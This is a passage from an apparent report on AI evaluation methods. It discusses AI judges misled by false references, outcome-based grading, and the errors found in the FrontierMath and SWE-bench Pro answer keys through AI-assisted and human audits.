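These results seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, whose judges often ignored a false reference. The difference may be that Lee and colleagues' false references contradicted familiar facts, while few models will have a strong prior about whether an obscure technical standard is still in force. Shah and colleagues also used newer judges, and GPT-5 had already followed false references almost perfectly in the earlier study. Shah and colleagues deleted only 24 replacements at a time and tested one kind of document, but a second random deletion, which overlapped with the first, gave similar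 results.

For some questions, the truth only becomes available later. An election settles a prediction about who will win it, regardless of any judge's opinion. But the prediction has to be precise enough to check, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the probability may still have been right. Testing that requires many such forecasts, to see whether about 70% of the events happened. Outcomes are even harder to use for grading advice, because a patient can recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice. Outcomes also arrive too late for developers who need a grade immediately.

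### Models that correct their own answer key

The people who check an answer key can miss most of its errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult math test that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI reported at the time that reviewers who rechecked a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

The true rate was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The two human reviews and the AI-assisted one may have defined errors differently, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

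If each error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the original test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the correction but the rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered all the models' scores about equally. The old scores were therefore misleading about how close AI was to the limits of the test, but roughly right about which model was best.

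The SWE-bench Pro audit, which also used AI, gives a better idea of how AI and human reviewers compare. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken.

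The filter seems to have raised few false alarms, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. However, the engineers could see the AI's analysis after forming their own view, which may have influenced some of them. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers picked as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-led review in 4.1%. Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many broken ones the filter missed.

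A model can improve the answer key that people use to grade it, as long as someone else checks its objections. OpenAI points out that finding flaws in the key used to be too expensive at this scale. But a model is most likely to object when it disagrees with the key, so errors they share tend to go unnoticed. Suppose a key is wrong on ten of 100 questions. A model gives the right answer to eight of these and the same wrong answer as the key to the other two. If people review only the disagreements, they will fix eight errors, but the model will still get credit for its two wrong answers. Using several models will help less if they share the mistake.

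The remedy is to check some of the answers on which the judges agree. Feng and colleagues labelled 400 answers, made up of all 167 on which their grader and the other AI judges disagreed and a random 233 of the remaining 831. Each of the 233 represents about 3.6 answers. If seven of them had been graded wrongly, the researchers could have estimated that about 25 of the 831 were, including errors that every judge had missed.
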